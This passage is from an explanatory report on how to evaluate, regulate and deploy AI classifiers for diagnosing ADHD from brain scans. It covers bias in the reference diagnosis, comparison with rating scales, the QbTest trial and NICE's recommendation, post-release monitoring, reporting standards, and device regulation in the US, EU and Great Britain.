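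Measuring sensitivity in girls as precisely as in the whole sample requires 246 girls with ADHD. If girls make up a third of the patients with ADHD, a clinic where half the referrals have the condition would need to enrol about 1,500 people. The clinic could enrol fewer people by stopping recruitment of boys once it has enough and continuing with girls, as long as it reports results separately for each sex.

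Testing the model on more people won't help if the reference diagnosis is biased. Suppose 100 girls in a study have ADHD, clinicians recognise 70 of them, and the model flags 63 of those 70 but only three of the other 30. Its measured sensitivity is 90% but its true sensitivity is 66%, because the 30 girls the clinicians missed aren't counted as cases, and the model misses most of them too. Having a panel fully assess everyone and look for less obvious symptoms reduces this problem, but may not remove it.

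Adults need separate studies. NICE's *Digital technologies for assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (2024) explains that clinicians assessing adults have fewer reports from people who see them daily and more alternative diagnoses to consider. Its committee therefore refused to apply children's results to adults. *EEG for Diagnosis of Adult ADHD* supports this caution. It found no consistent abnormality in adults' theta/beta ratio, although it accepted the evidence in children.

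### Comparing the model with a rating scale

A scan result that matches clinicians' diagnoses may still add no new information. Carlat compares the EEG test to a device that recognises apples perfectly, which is useless to anyone who can already see the apple. The obvious alternative to an ADHD classifier is a questionnaire that parents and teachers can complete in a few minutes.

The study of consecutive referrals can include this comparison with little extra work. The developers set two rules in advance, one using the rating scale alone and one combining it with the model, and apply both to the same people. The panel should not see the ratings, as in any test of a questionnaire.

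Suppose that among 492 referrals, adding the model corrects 50 of the scale's errors and introduces 30 new ones. The net gain is 20 more people classified correctly, or 4.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 7.6. This is statistically significant, but the true gain could be as small as one patient in 200. That might be acceptable for a five-minute app but probably not for an MRI scan. The money for the scan might do more good if spent on clinicians' time.

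### What a trial can add: the QbTest

Accuracy studies can't show whether clinicians will use a result well. There is evidence on this for QbTest, the computer task with a motion-tracking camera, but not for the EEG system. NICE's committee had one randomised trial, AQUA, in which ten UK sites assessed children with or without access to the test result. When clinicians could see the result, more children had a diagnostic decision within six months, and the clinicians were more confident and ruled out ADHD more often. Five before-and-after studies found that patients needed fewer consultations.

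The evidence on accuracy was weak. Sensitivity in the trial was lower with QbTest than without it, although the difference was not statistically significant. Specificity was low in both groups. The accuracy figures also left out the many children who had no decision after six months. NICE still recommended the test for ages 6 to 17, as an option alongside a full assessment. Its economic model estimated a cost of £6,184 for each additional year of life in full health, and QbTest remained good value in almost all the alternative scenarios, including ones that assumed the test made diagnosis less accurate.

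NICE's decision to recommend QbTest was reasonable for a cheap test that clinicians combine with everything else they know, but its maker, Qbtech, claims more than the evidence supports. In *QbTest is the first digital technology recommended by NICE to assess ADHD*, Qbtech promises "faster, more accurate diagnostic decisions". The trial supports the claim about speed, but NICE called the effect on accuracy uncertain. NICE also found too little evidence to recommend QbTest for adults, or to say whether it helps most in complicated cases.

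A neural network would need a trial of its own, because NICE did not accept QbTest's results as evidence even for similar products. Carlat proposed randomising 200 children to assessment with or without the EEG test. A trial of that size would usually detect an increase from 50% to 70% in the share of families with a decision after six months. Detecting an increase from 50% to 60% would take about 770 children. A blinded panel should also check whether the decisions were right, because a misleading test can still make them faster and more confident.

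A screening trial has to start with children who have not been referred. Some schools or practices would offer the test and others would not, and researchers would follow the children in both groups long enough to see whether screening improved their lives. They would also have to count the families who had an unnecessary assessment and the children whose parents stopped seeking help after a false all-clear.

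### Monitoring after release

A model that passes its trial can fail later, when a clinic replaces its scanner, updates its software or starts to see different patients. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of children flagged. If a screening model is expected to flag 23% of children, it will normally flag about 204 to 256 of every 1,000. A count of 300 should prompt an investigation, though a normal count does not prove that the model is still flagging the right children.

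Accuracy becomes harder to measure once clinicians can see the model's output. They may defer to it, and their diagnoses will then match the output more often even if the model is wrong. A service can avoid this by hiding the output for a small random sample of patients until clinicians have made their diagnosis. In screening, the service also has to assess a random sample of the children whom the model cleared.

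### Reporting standards, clinical guidelines and device rules

Three recent standards help readers check whether a team has done this work. They come from international groups of methodologists.

| Standard | Purpose | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Reporting the development or testing of a prediction model | 27 items, including the source of the data, sample size, missing values, any rebalancing of classes, fairness, and the availability of code |
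| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging the quality of a prediction model and its risk of bias | Questions about participants, inputs, outcome and analysis, with separate sets for development and testing |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Reporting a study of diagnostic accuracy | 40 items, including how the study chose patients, the reference diagnosis, blinding, the AI version, and possible bias between groups |

TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI require open reporting but not good performance, so a study of a useless model can satisfy both. Readers use PROBAST+AI to judge the study itself, and a study with data leakage or healthy controls should rate poorly.

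Clinical guidelines do not include brain scans in the diagnosis of ADHD. According to the World Federation of ADHD's 2021 consensus statement, clinicians cannot diagnose ADHD from brain imaging alone. The assessment NICE requires does not include a scan.

Permission to sell a device does not mean that guidelines recommend it. In the United States, a 2013 FDA order created a category for EEG aids to psychiatric assessment. Makers of later products in this category must report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values in the intended setting, show that repeated measurements agree, and include safeguards against stand-alone use. The category is still active. According to FDA records, a delirium monitor entered it in December 2025 with an approved plan for future changes to the device. An MRI classifier would not fit this category and would need another route to market.

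In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis normally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class, IIa, so an independent body must check it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for such devices on data quality, human oversight and record-keeping. Its original text applies these from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

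Great Britain's medical device regulations are still based on older EU law and can put some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. NICE then decides separately whether to recommend a product to the health service.

### Whether to use a model earlier as decision support

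Developers have a serious case for introducing a model before every study is complete. Patient experts told NICE that waits can last for years and cause anxiety and even suicide. If a clinician makes the final decision, an imperfect model may do little harm, and it could help where the evidence is missing or contradictory. In the EEG company's trial, the aid's results matched the panel's for 35 of the 36 patients about whom clinicians were uncertain. Diagnosis without a model is far from perfect, so delaying its use has drawbacks too.

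This argument is weak because a clinician's involvement protects patients only if the clinician can tell when the model is wrong. A psychiatrist can ask a teacher about a surprising rating but cannot get that kind of explanation from a network that uses 80,000 connectivity values. Busy services may also use a support tool to decide who gets an assessment at all. Moving children with low scores down a waiting list has much the same effect as giving them a negative diagnosis without meeting them. Clinical experts warned NICE about this use of QbTest and similar products, and the committee ruled it out.

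Early release also makes the missing evidence harder to collect, because the model will influence later diagnoses. Developers can avoid this by running the model silently, so that it scores every referral but nobody in the clinic sees the scores until the blinded study is over. A silent run puts no patient at risk from a wrong score and can begin as soon as the model is frozen.

If the silent study goes well, a service under pressure to adopt the model can introduce it at a few clinics at a time, in random order. The clinics still waiting serve as the comparison group, so the service can test the model during the rollout and stop if patients at the first clinics do worse.
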